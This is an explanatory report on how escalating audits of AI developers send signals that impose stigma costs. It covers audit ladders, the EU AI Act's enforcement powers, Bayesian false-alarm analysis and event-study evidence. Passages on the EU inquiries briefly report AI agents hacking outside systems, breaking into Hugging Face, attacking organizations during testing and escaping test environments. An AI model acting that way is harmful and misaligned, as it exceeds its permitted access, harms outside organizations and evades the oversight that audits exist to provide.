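# Signaling and stigma costs when an AI audit escalates

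## What escalation is and who sees it

An AI audit is an examination of an AI developer's models, safety practices or computing facilities by someone outside the developer. The authority, meaning the body that runs the audit, may be a regulator, a private auditor or a treaty organization. It mostly runs routine checks, which are fixed tests or reports required of every audited party. Occasionally a test result looks wrong or an incident comes to light, and the authority may then ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), interviews with staff or a visit to a data center. This move from routine checks to deeper access is an escalation. The result or incident that prompts it is the trigger, and the closer examination that follows is a deep audit.

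An escalation gives the authority evidence, but anyone who notices it can infer that the authority saw a reason to look. The reason may be a real violation, or it may be an odd result with a harmless cause, in which case the party was complying and the escalation is a false alarm. Investors, customers and foreign governments usually cannot tell which while the deep audit is running, and they do not have to wait for the outcome before they act.

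### Why audits have tiers

Secrecy is one reason an authority does not examine everyone in depth all the time. Weights and training code are files, and a person who can read them can often copy them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI, therefore suggests that a routine compliance test should at minimum output only a yes or a no. Such an answer carries one bit of information, while the weights of a large model may take up terabytes. Even an output of a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or a little training data. But a bare "no" gives the authority little idea of what went wrong, and a deep audit is the way to find out.

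The other reason is that deep audits need people who understand frontier models, and authorities have few of them. Some months before the European Union's AI Office gained its enforcement powers, Agence Europe reported that it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. An office of that size can send a questionnaire to every developer but can read the code of only some.

A company can give auditors deep access without being under suspicion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", with more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's own word at the higher levels. It recommends the lowest level, which it equates with the best of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and the next level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two are not yet feasible. Agreeing to a higher level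 in advance does not put a company under suspicion. The paper also recommends reviews after particular events, such as a new release or a serious incident. A review after a release singles nobody out, because every developer releases models, but a review after an incident singles out the developer involved.

### A ladder for an agreement between states

In an appendix, Baker and colleagues list the options open to an authority with inconclusive evidence, such as a whistleblower's hint or a technical anomaly that may have a legitimate explanation. They order the options from least to most severe.

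The mildest step an authority can take is to request clarification. This is modeled on the standing consultative commission of arms control, a permanent body of experts who deal with ambiguities before they turn into accusations. The authority gets an explanation but no new access, so the request is not yet an escalation.

The next step is a focused investigation, in which the authority applies its usual methods more intensively to the organization, facility, activity or employees in doubt. It might draw larger random samples of chips, workloads or interviewees, or assign more analysts and satellites to one site. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do something similar when they re-establish the physical inventory of a nuclear facility, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues see some benefit in the expense, because it gives the audited party a reason to keep its records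 in order.

If doubt remains, the authority can use methods that the agreement would not normally allow. With the party's cooperation, compliance tests could reveal more than a yes or a no. People as well as automated programs could review the party's declarations, starting with the party's own employees. As a last step, if necessary, the authority's inspectors could read the code, which would break the confidentiality that the rest of the scheme protects.

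In extreme cases the authority could demand a precautionary pause, in which the party switches off some or all of its AI computing clusters during the investigation. A pause rules out a continuing violation on the machines the party has declared, but not on hidden ones. Its economic cost could be high.

Baker and colleagues add partial penalties, which the enforcing parties would either reduce in size or impose only with some probability. These are meant to stop a party from committing many small, deniable violations that add up to a large one. They are harsh because a party that was complying could be penalized.

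No authority has yet followed these escalation steps. The short appendix does not specify who besides the two sides would learn of each step.

### The European Union's ladder

The EU's AI Act already sets out steps for escalation in law. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, began enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). *Article 91* of the Act covers requests for information, *Article 92* evaluations of models, *Article 93* corrective measures and *Article 101* fines.

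In a request for information, the Commission asks the provider, the company that offers the model, for the documentation it must keep under the Act and for anything else needed to judge compliance. The Commission must state the request's purpose, its legal basis, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Whether a request counts as an escalation depends on who receives it. A request sent to every provider is a routine check, but one sent to a single provider after an incident comes much closer to an accusation, even though the Commission is only asking for documents in both cases. Before the powers took effect, Christoph (2026) asked in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* whether the office would use such requests as a routine supervisory tool or reserve them for exceptional cases.

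Deep access begins with a model evaluation. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then evaluate the model only if the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm), in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. An outsider who learns only that an evaluation has begun can therefore infer that one of these grounds applied.

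*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the European Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, lets the Commission ask for a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure during an evaluation. The Commission may also ask to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with it, and to have every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can appoint outside experts to do the work and require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

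The Commission imposes fines through formal proceedings. It sends the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to answer them in writing. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph estimates that 3% is more than €9 billion. The Commission can also impose a separate fine for refusing to hand over documents or open a model for evaluation, so refusing to cooperate is a risky way for a provider to limit an audit.

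These steps do not always happen in order. The Commission can request information and evaluate a model without opening proceedings. In urgent cases, if it finds an apparent infringement, it can keep a model off the market before proceedings begin. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before making a formal request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk and the Commission makes them binding, the matter can end at that stage.

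### Who is watching

The people who might react to an escalation have different stakes in it. Most of the reactions below are plausible but have not been measured.

- Investors may sell, or ask for better terms in the next funding round. On 31 July 2026 Commission officials said they were in talks with the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had hacked into outside systems, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A note for traders, Newsquawk's *European Commission says it is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI*, classed the contact as early engagement rather than enforcement. It added that both firms were private, so that any direct effect on share prices would run through their listed partners and investors. Harm can thus reach companies that nobody is auditing.
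- Customers may postpone a contract, line up a second supplier or ask for guarantees. Firms that build their own products on the model have the most to fear, because a recall would take away the thing their product runs on.
- Rivals may use the news in sales pitches or to recruit uneasy staff. They also learn something about the authority. Christoph recalls the early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms: companies that might have treated compliance as a formality took it more seriously once they saw the Commission requesting information and publishing preliminary findings. Some visibility, then, does useful work.
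- Other states may suspect that a treaty partner is cheating and resume whatever they had agreed to give up. Baker and colleagues start from the premise that states may not limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same. Outside a treaty, a foreign regulator may open an inquiry of its own.
- The public, including the press and legislators, may lose trust in the company or call for harsher steps. At a press briefing on 11 September 2026 a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, and a Commission spokesman replied that "in extreme cases" the Commission could withdraw or even recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, turned that answer into a headline about the EU threatening recalls.

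These observers learn of an escalation by announcement, by leak or by inference from what they can see.

An announcement can come from the authority or the company, and it need not name anyone. In AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), for instance, the Commission says it has written to more than 30 companies but does not name them.

Leaks become more likely as an audit escalates because more people know about it. A few lawyers and engineers can answer a request for documents. By the time of an EU model evaluation, the AI Board also knows, as do the employees who set up access to the model and perhaps a team of outside experts. Any of them could talk to a reporter despite confidentiality rules.

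Outsiders can infer an escalation even if no insider leaks it. They see a company postpone a promised release, launch a model everywhere except Europe, or take a large computing cluster out of service, and they guess at the cause. They will often guess wrong, because bugs and chip shortages also delay releases. In a market that expects audits, a company can therefore attract suspicion even when no authority has escalated against it.

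News coverage also blurs the difference between the steps. The summary of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the EU as "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic, while Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports the same step as a request for information. A designer who carefully distinguishes the steps should not count on the public to see the difference.

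### Signaling cost and direct cost

A deep audit has direct costs even if nobody outside hears of it. Engineers stop other work to set up access and answer questions. Inspectors see code the company would rather keep private, and one of them may take some of it when they leave. During a precautionary pause, expensive chips sit idle.

The signaling cost is the harm that comes from what others infer from the escalation, such as a lost contract, a lower valuation, or a treaty partner that starts to hedge. Stigma is the part of that harm that lasts even after the authority has cleared the party.

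A thought experiment separates the direct costs of a deep audit from its signaling costs. If the audit took place in perfect secrecy, whatever it still cost the party would be a direct cost. If it used up no time and exposed no secrets, but everyone knew about it, whatever it cost would be a signaling cost. When a release is delayed, the sales that the company loses while the model waits for the evaluators are a direct cost, and the customers who leave because they read the delay as a sign of trouble are a signaling cost.

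The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Tests with yes-or-no outputs and inspections on the company's own premises protect secrets but don't prevent bad publicity. A prompt public clearance can help with publicity, though it doesn't recover the time engineers have lost. Proposals for AI audits have so far focused far more on direct costs than on stigma. Baker and colleagues compare verification methods by their chance of catching a violation, frequency of false alarms, confidentiality, security, setup time and expense. They don't include what a false alarm would lead third parties to believe, although a compliant party may fear that cost most.

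### Where the evidence comes from

Few AI audits have escalated in public. The EU's powers are four months old. In late November 2026, the Commission was still putting questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop, the AI Office is asking outside experts how it should evaluate the riskiest models. Brundage and colleagues point out that private audits rest largely on contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, so even a deep audit may leave nothing for researchers to study.

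Much of the evidence has to come from older fields. Financial regulators have long investigated listed companies, and share prices show how investors reacted and when. Arms control has decades of experience with inspections that one state requests because it suspects another, and with the extra inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency can seek. Neither field closely matches AI auditing. Many AI developers have no share price to watch, and there are so few leading developers that withholding a company's name may do little to hide its identity. States that inspect each other's weapons do not have customers who can leave.

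## Working out what an escalation tells an observer

An observer who hears of an escalation can work out how worried to be from three numbers: the base rate, which is the share of audited parties in violation; how often the trigger fires for violators; and how often it fires for compliant parties. AI audits are too new to supply real values, so the ones here are invented. Suppose 5% of audited parties are in violation, and the trigger fires for 80% of violators and 5% of compliant parties.

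### Bayes' rule with the numbers filled in

The calculation is easiest to do by counting cases. Suppose an authority audits 4,000 parties, a number far larger than the number of leading AI developers but chosen to keep the counts in whole numbers. Of these, 200 are in violation and 3,800 comply. The trigger fires for 160 of the violators and 190 of the compliant parties, so the authority escalates 350 times. The chance that an escalated party is in violation is therefore 160 out of 350, or about 46%.

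More than half of the escalations are therefore false alarms, even though the trigger fires for only one compliant party in twenty. Compliant parties outnumber violators 19 to 1, so a low error rate among them produces more escalations than a high detection rate among violators.

The absence of an escalation is informative too. Of the 3,650 parties the authority leaves alone, 40 are violators that the trigger missed, so an observer who sees no escalation should lower their estimate of the chance of violation from 5% to about 1.1%.

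Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the same answer without the counting:

P(violation | escalation) = (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.0875 ≈ 0.46

The numerator is the chance that a party is in violation and the trigger fires. The denominator is the chance that the trigger fires at all.

Odds make it quicker to try other numbers. Before the escalation, the odds of violation are 1:19. The trigger is 16 times as likely to fire for a violator as for a compliant party (80% divided by 5%), so an escalation multiplies the odds by 16, to 16:19, which is again 46%. The multiplier depends on the trigger, so it is the same for observers who start with different beliefs. An investor who put the chance of violation at one in five for a particular developer would go from 1:4 to 16:4, or 80%, so the same escalation does more damage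 to a developer with a poor reputation.

### Innocent parties gain on average

Before the audit, an observer with no other information puts every compliant party's risk of being a violator at 5%. If escalations are visible, that estimate falls to 1.1% for 3,610 of the 3,800 compliant parties and rises to 46% for the other 190. The average estimate falls to about 3.3% for compliant parties and rises to about 37% for violators.

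This does not depend on the particular numbers. Hart and Rinott (2020) proved in *Posterior Probabilities* that a person who knows the truth should expect new evidence to move an uninformed observer toward it on average, unless the evidence carries no information. A developer that knows it is complying is in that person's position. As long as it does not know whether the trigger will fire, it should expect visible escalation to improve its standing.

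However, the gains and losses are very uneven. Each of the 3,610 gains about 4 percentage points, while each of the 190 loses about 41. A developer that cannot survive a large loss may reasonably prefer that nobody sees any escalations, even though it would gain on average if they were visible.

Hart and Rinott also warn that the result can reverse for a subgroup. Some compliant parties may trip the trigger more often than others, for instance because the routine tests do not suit their models' unusual design. If observers cannot tell these parties from the rest, a compliant party loses on average when it trips the trigger more than 8.75% of the time, the escalation rate across all 4,000 parties. At 20%, its average assessed risk doubles to 10%. To find out whether its regime is fair to innocent parties, an authority therefore has to look at which parties set off false alarms as well as how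 many false alarms there are.

### Why a net cost needs something more

Assessed risk rises to 46% for the 350 escalated parties and falls to 1.1% for the 3,650 others, so the average across all 4,000 stays at exactly 5%. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) derives the general rule that a rational observer's expected belief after the evidence equals their belief before it. A rational observer who expected the evidence to raise their suspicion on average would already have been more suspicious.

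Visible escalation therefore has no net cost if harm is proportional to assessed risk. Suppose lenders charged every developer a little more for each percentage point of risk. Escalated developers would pay more and the others less, and the total would stay the same. To show that signaling has a net cost to society, one has to show that reactions are out of proportion to risk or that observers do not reason this way.

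Many reactions are out of proportion because they are all-or-nothing, such as cancelling a contract or withdrawing from a treaty. Suppose each party has one large customer, who cancels once the assessed risk passes 20%. If customers can't see escalations, every party's assessed risk is 5% and nobody loses a contract. If they can, 350 parties lose their contracts, 190 of them innocent. The other 3,650 look safer than before but gain nothing, because their customers would have stayed anyway.

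A threshold can also work in the parties' favor. If customers refused to deal with anyone above 3%, no party would have a contract at the start, and 3,650 would gain one if escalation were visible. The effect depends on whether observers already trust the audited parties enough to deal with them.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show how large the effect of a threshold can be. In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without an investigation, she acquits everyone. A prosecutor who wants convictions may choose how to investigate but must report the results honestly. His best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to 60, half of them guilty, which is just enough for the judge to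 convict. She convicts all 60 although she knows that only 30 are guilty and understands how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Her belief in guilt, averaged over all 100 defendants, is still 30%. She reaches the right verdict for 70 of them, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

An authority has no reason to maximize cancellations, but a carelessly chosen trigger could come close to doing so. Even then, not every canceled contract is a loss to society, since a customer who leaves a violator may be better off. The net loss is the amount by which the harm from innocent parties' lost contracts exceeds what customers gain by avoiding violators.

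### Observers who ignore base rates

The calculation also assumes that observers use the base rate, but good experimental evidence shows that many people do not. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2022) told 64 students that 15 of 100 projects were successes and that a test of a project was right 80% of the time. They then asked for the chance that a project with a positive test was a success. The correct answer is 41%, which fewer than 5% of the students gave. The average answer was 64%, and 56% of the students answered exactly as if successes and failures were equally common.

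Experience helped only partly. The students repeated the task for 200 rounds and saw the true result after each one, yet their average answer was still 54% at the end. Two other groups did much better. The average fell to 42% in a group told after the first round that their answer was wrong, and to 44% in a group shown a running table of how often positive tests had turned out to be successes. An authority could offer observers a similar record by publishing how its past escalations ended.

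An observer who ignores the base rate overestimates the risk of parties that were not escalated as well as those that were. With the invented trigger, an observer who starts by treating violation and compliance as equally likely will put the chance of violation at 94% after an escalation and 17% without one. The average estimate for compliant parties then rises from 5% to about 21%, so innocent parties as a group lose from visible escalation. The students also overestimated the risk after a negative test, when their first answers averaged 22% and the correct answer was 4%.

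It is uncertain how far this applies to investors or foreign ministries. The subjects were undergraduates who could earn at most $25 for a good answer, and people who assess risk for a living may do better. But Esponda and colleagues note that doctors make the same mistake with medical tests, and people who watch AI audits will not get 200 rounds of practice.

Observers can react too weakly or too strongly to an escalation. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* reviews studies in which people gave too little weight to new evidence, and such people would react too weakly. In the model in *Base-Rate Neglect*, people who underuse their earlier beliefs rely on the most recent signals, and their opinions never settle however much evidence they have. For them, one escalation could outweigh a company's years of uneventful checks.

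### A stricter trigger

One way to protect innocent parties is to require stronger evidence before escalating. Suppose a stricter trigger fires for 50% of violators and 0.5% of compliant parties. The table compares this trigger with the original for the same 4,000 parties.

| | Original trigger (80% and 5%) | Stricter trigger (50% and 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations | 350 | 119 |
| False alarms | 190 | 19 |
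| Violators missed | 40 | 100 |
| Chance of violation after an escalation | 46% | 84% |
| Chance of violation without one | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| Average assessed risk of compliant parties | 3.3% | 3.0% |

The stricter trigger cuts false alarms from 190 to 19, but each remaining one is much more damaging to the developer. Under the looser trigger, a wrongly escalated developer can truthfully point out that most escalations come to nothing. That defense is no longer true under the stricter trigger. Five out of six escalations now concern a real violator, so rational observers will treat even an innocent developer as probably guilty once it is escalated.

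To tell which trigger does less harm to innocent parties, a designer needs to know how observers react as well as how many false alarms each trigger produces. If customers cancel when the probability of guilt exceeds 20%, 190 innocent parties lose their contracts under the original trigger and 19 under the stricter one. If customers cancel only above 50%, none lose their contracts under the original trigger, where the probability is 46%, but 19 still do under the stricter one.

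The stricter trigger also misses 100 violators instead of 40, but it needs about a third as many deep audits, which helps when reviewers are scarce. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) studies a regulator whose staff must review violations flagged by AI. When the staff are at capacity, the rate of false positives matters as much as how intensively the regulator looks for violations.

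### What silence reveals about the authority

A long period without escalations is reassuring only if the authority would have acted on a bad result. It may lack the staff or the will to act, and firms also draw conclusions about whether it does.

Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models a firm that does not know how capable its inspector is. A constrained inspector audits at a fixed low rate. A functioning one can choose low or high effort and audits more often at either level. In each period the firm decides whether to comply, and both sides then see whether an audit takes place. The chance of an audit does not depend on what the firm has done, so a missed audit reveals nothing about the firm's conduct, but it is evidence that the inspector is constrained.

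In one of Lukyanov's numerical examples, a constrained inspector audits 2% of the time, and a functioning one audits 20% of the time with low effort and 80% with high effort. The firm initially thinks the two types are equally likely. Each missed audit multiplies the odds that the inspector is constrained by at least 0.98/0.80, or 1.225. After seven in a row, the firm puts the chance of a constrained inspector at 81% or more and expects an audit at most 17% of the time. At that rate, any firm not committed to compliance does better by violating, so it violates even if the inspector is functioning and making a high effort. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap. An audit that finds nothing counters the trap, because it shows that the inspector can still carry out audits.

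The seven periods are enough to guarantee a violation under the example's assumptions, but they are not a forecast. For a very patient firm in a similar example, the guarantee takes 9,892 periods. Other work does support the direction of the effect. *Fraud Power Laws* (Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou, 2024) models managers who think less of the monitor each time they get away with manipulating earnings, and whose frauds grow steeply. Cheynel and colleagues built the model to explain why very large frauds are relatively common in data on misstated accounts.

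Unlike Lukyanov's audits, escalations depend on the party's conduct, so observers can learn about both the party and the authority when no escalation occurs. In the example of 4,000 parties, suppose observers think there is an even chance that the authority never escalates, whatever it finds. The absence of an escalation then lowers the chance of violation from 5% to only 3.1%, instead of 1.1%. An escalation still raises it to 46%, because it proves that the authority does act. Doubt about the authority therefore deprives compliant parties of much of the reassurance they would get from not being escalated, while a false alarm harms them just as much. If the audited parties share the doubt, more of them may violate, which would raise the base rate.

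Silence can also be a deliberate choice. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025) models a financial auditor who tells a manager what she would accept only if it falls within a certain range. If she says nothing, the manager can infer that it falls outside. An AI authority that comments on some practices and not others gives developers a similar hint about what will trigger an escalation.

Making enforcement visible to other firms does not reliably improve their behavior. In *Peer Learning, Enforcement, and Reputation*, Chen, Du and colleagues model firms that misbehave to test how strict a regulator is. In the model, letting firms see each other's misconduct and the regulator's response deters misconduct if the regulator cares moderately about its reputation, but encourages it if the regulator cares a great deal.

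### Observers rarely know the error rates

Most of these results assume that observers know how the evidence came about. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model sees exactly how the prosecutor set up the investigation, and the firm in Lukyanov's model knows how often each type of inspector audits. An investor who reads that a regulator has asked for a developer's source code has no such information.

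The answer depends heavily on the missing numbers. With a base rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, an escalation implies an 81% chance of violation if the trigger fires for 1% of compliant parties, but only a 17% chance if it fires for 20% of them. Adding randomly chosen deep audits would lower the chance further, provided observers knew about them.

Observers may also know more than the calculation allows for. If the press has reported the incident that set off the trigger, observers have revised their beliefs before the authority acts, and the escalation adds little information. It adds the most when the authority has acted on a test result that nobody else has seen, which is also when outsiders are least able to judge how reliable the trigger is.

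## Estimating the harm to a company

When a listed company comes under investigation, its share price reflects investors' reaction to the news within minutes. But share prices also move for many unrelated reasons, so financial economists use an event study, which compares how a share's price moved around an announcement with how it would probably have moved without it.

### How an event study works

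Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, use the standard version of the method. From 260 trading days of prices before an announcement, they estimate how a company's share normally moves with the market. Alpha is the share's average return on a day when the market stands still, and beta is how strongly it follows the market. The part of a day's return that the market does not explain is the abnormal return:

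abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

Suppose a share with an alpha of zero and a beta of 1.5 falls 5% on a day when the market falls 2%. A fall of 3% would have been normal, so the abnormal return is −2%. Researchers add up each company's abnormal returns for a few days around the announcement, then average the totals over many companies so that most of the effect of unrelated news cancels out.

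The method works only if the announcement surprises investors. If they already thought an investigation was 60% likely, the price moves by only 40% of the full effect when it is announced. The method also fails if other important news about the company comes out on the same days.

Even a clean result does not measure the harm to innocent companies. With the hypothetical trigger from the previous section, 46% of escalated parties are violators, and a fall in their share prices is partly a correct forecast of fines and lost business. Estimating stigma requires separating the fine from the damage to reputation and following companies that were ultimately not charged.

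### Separating reputation from the fine

Armour and colleagues could separate reputational losses from legal costs because of how British regulators worked. From 2001 to early 2011, the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally announced nothing until they had established misconduct and set the penalty, so investors usually learned of the investigation, the verdict and the fine on the same day. Shareholder lawsuits were almost unknown in Britain, so the fine and any compensation were the firm's only legal costs. UK regulators later began to name some firms earlier in the process, a practice that has been disputed.

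Of 341 cases, 83 involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. Armour and colleagues dropped 28 of these because the news had come out early, 7 because the regulator did not state the amount of compensation, and 8 because of a change of ownership or other company news. In the remaining 40, share prices fell by an average of 1.68% over three days, after adjusting for market movements. Fines averaged 0.15% of a company's value and compensation 0.12%. The other 1.41% is the reputational loss, meaning the cost of customers and investors dealing with the company on worse terms in future. It is about nine times the average fine, or five times the fine and compensation together.

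This loss averaged 2.31% in the 26 cases where companies had wronged their own customers or investors. In the 14 cases where the victims were outsiders, for instance because a bank had neglected its money-laundering checks, there was no significant loss. The size of the fine made no difference, and larger companies lost a smaller share of their value. When Armour and colleagues put back most of the cases they had excluded, the average fall in share prices shrank from 1.68% to 0.92%, so early leaks and unrelated news can hide much of an effect.

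All these companies had broken the rules, whereas an escalation is only evidence that a company may have. In *Stock market reaction to regulatory investigation announcements* (2014), Wu and Zhang studied China, where the regulator announces investigations. They found that share prices fell about 6% around the announcement of an investigation and 2% around the later sanction, so investors apparently reacted before the verdict.

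Who investigates also matters. *Stock market reactions to regulatory investigations* (Jain, Jain and Rezaee, 2010) studied 245 US companies implicated in backdating stock options, which means choosing a grant date in hindsight to make the options more valuable. Share prices fell modestly when a company announced an internal investigation, more when the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating, and most when the Justice Department was. Since the suspected misconduct was of the same kind throughout, the differences reflect who was investigating, but they may also reflect how serious each case was, because the Justice Department brings criminal charges and can pick the worst cases. A review by an AI developer's own board should likewise do less damage than the same questions from a prosecutor.

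As Bayes' rule predicts, both studies found bigger losses at companies that investors had more reason to doubt. In China, these companies had managed their earnings more heavily the year before, and in the United States, they had weaker governance and poorer financial statements.

### Companies that faced no charges

The best evidence on companies that faced no charges comes from the SEC's confidential files. *Is “Not Guilty” the Same as “Innocent”?* (Solomon and Soltes, 2021) used records of all the SEC's financial fraud investigations, whatever the outcome. Benefits Canada reported that Solomon and Soltes obtained the records through Freedom of Information requests and that the investigations began between 2002 and 2005. The sample included about 600 investigations, according to IR Impact's *Airing your dirty laundry can irritate your investors* (2019).

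According to *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (2020), an American company usually doesn't have to disclose an SEC investigation, even when enforcement action is likely. Solomon and Soltes could therefore take companies that the SEC had investigated but not charged, and compare those that told investors with those that stayed silent. The companies that disclosed did 11.7% worse over the following year. They were also more likely to face shareholder class actions, and their chief executives were 14% more likely to leave.

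This comparison comes close to isolating the signaling cost because the two groups differ in whether outsiders knew. Both had to pay lawyers and give up executives' time, so most of the direct cost cancels out.

The groups may also differ in other ways, because managers chose whether to disclose. A manager might disclose because the investigation has become serious, because the company is about to correct its accounts, or because a reporter has found out. Such a company might have done badly even if it had stayed silent, and the 11.7% would then overstate the effect of disclosure. The figure could instead understate the effect if managers disclose mainly when they expect investors to stay calm.

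The confidential records remove part of this problem. Without them, a researcher could only compare companies known to be under investigation with companies in general, most of which had given the SEC no cause for concern. Leaving out companies that the SEC later sanctioned removes another difference. Solomon and Soltes also found that more prominent disclosures were associated with worse returns, as expected if publicity itself does harm. But managers also choose how prominent to make a disclosure, and they may use press releases for the cases that worry them most. None of this is as good as random disclosure, and Solomon and Soltes say only that their results are "consistent with" markets punishing transparency. The most likely reasons for disclosing suggest a company in trouble, so 11.7% is better treated as a high estimate than a typical one.

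In an earlier summary of the work, Solomon (2019) reported that investors had some ability to tell which investigations would end in sanctions. That summary put the gap at 12.7% after one year, and IR Impact puts it at almost 7% after two months, so the gap widened over the year. Some of the investigations may still have been open at the end of that year.

Surprisingly, American companies without charges lost far more than British companies with proven violations. Several differences between the studies could explain this. The American cases all concerned fraud, which casts doubt on a company's accounts, while the British ones included late reports and misleading advertisements. American companies also faced shareholder lawsuits. A comparison over a year picks up everything else that happened to the two groups, whereas a three-day window leaves little time for unrelated events to affect the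 result. Anyone estimating the harm to an AI developer should try both figures.

### What carries over to AI developers

Investors put a price on an unlisted developer only when it raises money, and by then months of other news have also affected the price, which makes the effect of an escalation hard to isolate. Researchers could instead track the share price of a listed company that owns a stake in the developer, but the effect would be small. If the stake makes up 5% of the owner's value, a 10% fall in the developer's value lowers the owner's value by only 0.5%.

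A developer may also depend on a few large customers, each of whom either stays or leaves, so an average over many companies is a poor guide to the harm it would suffer. Fortune (2026) reported that the US Department of War, in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its model Claude, said in June 2026 that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) lists a judgment of 27 August that the department's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation. The dispute did not involve an audit, but it shows how quickly a large customer can leave, and a court ruling may come too late to bring it back.

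The British result about outsiders may not hold for AI. It suggests that a developer suspected of endangering the public would lose less than one suspected of misleading its customers, but recalling a dangerous model would hurt the developer's customers too.

### Reactions to AI investigations so far

As of early December 2026, no one has published a measurement of how investors or customers react to an official investigation of an AI developer. The recent cases mostly show why this reaction is hard to measure.

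The EU's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic became public in stages, so investors already knew part of the story at each stage. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organizations during testing. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

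Anthropic had been listed for less than three weeks by then, far short of the 260 trading days in the British study. Its shares were also volatile. They rose 9% on 3 December, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic auf Rekordhoch* (2026), and were down 7% the next day, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney's *Anthropic日内跌幅扩大至7%* (2026). News of the EU investigations came out the same day as the fall, but the timing gives no good reason to link the two. Eastmoney reported the fall at 10:07 a.m. New York time and relayed the news of the investigations almost three hours later, in *Anthropic与OpenAI因AI智能体逃逸问题面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), though Bloomberg's own story may have appeared somewhat before the relay.

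A single company would be a poor guide even with a longer price history. The British figures imply that individual companies' three-day reactions typically differed from the average by more than 5 percentage points, so an effect of 1.68% can be detected across 40 companies but not in one.

Nvidia has a long price history, but news of two investigations, neither of them an AI audit, came within two weeks. On 9 November its shares opened more than 6% lower after its board announced an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted its chief executive, as Rahman (2026) reported in *Nvidia spy drama sparks second stock market shock in a week*. They fell more than 11% on 20 November, when news broke that the SEC was examining its accounting. Tangermann (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*, also mentions the chief executive's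 resignation and a fall of more than 4.5% in the Nasdaq index. If Nvidia's beta were 1.5, the market alone would account for nearly 7 of the 11 percentage points.

Before Anthropic's listing, traders could bet on its value through futures on a crypto exchange. According to Oninvest, these fell about 4% on news of US government restrictions in June 2026 and then more than recovered. The restrictions were an official order, a stronger step than an investigation, and nobody has adjusted the figure for movements in the wider market.

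Anthropic's share offering went ahead while the company was under investigation. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into possible consumer harms from several AI developers on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On 26 October, the day Anthropic pitched its offering to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic still set out to raise about $61 billion (Law360, *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*). Nobody knows what price the shares would have fetched without the inquiry, but in an offering of that size, every 1% off the price means about $610 million less for the company.

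### What AI companies tell investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must list the main risks to its business. Anthropic's IPO filing lists the FTC inquiry, its possible liability for what AI agents do, and the models that escaped from testing, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*. Anthropic also warns that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). This warning gives investors a reason to discount an investigation, because it might reflect politics as well as misconduct.

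Harm can also spread from one kind of customer to another. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the government's attitude could damage its relations with customers. According to Gizmodo, SpaceX said in its prospectus that exploitative images made by its Grok model might lead to "reputational damage" or "user or advertiser backlash".

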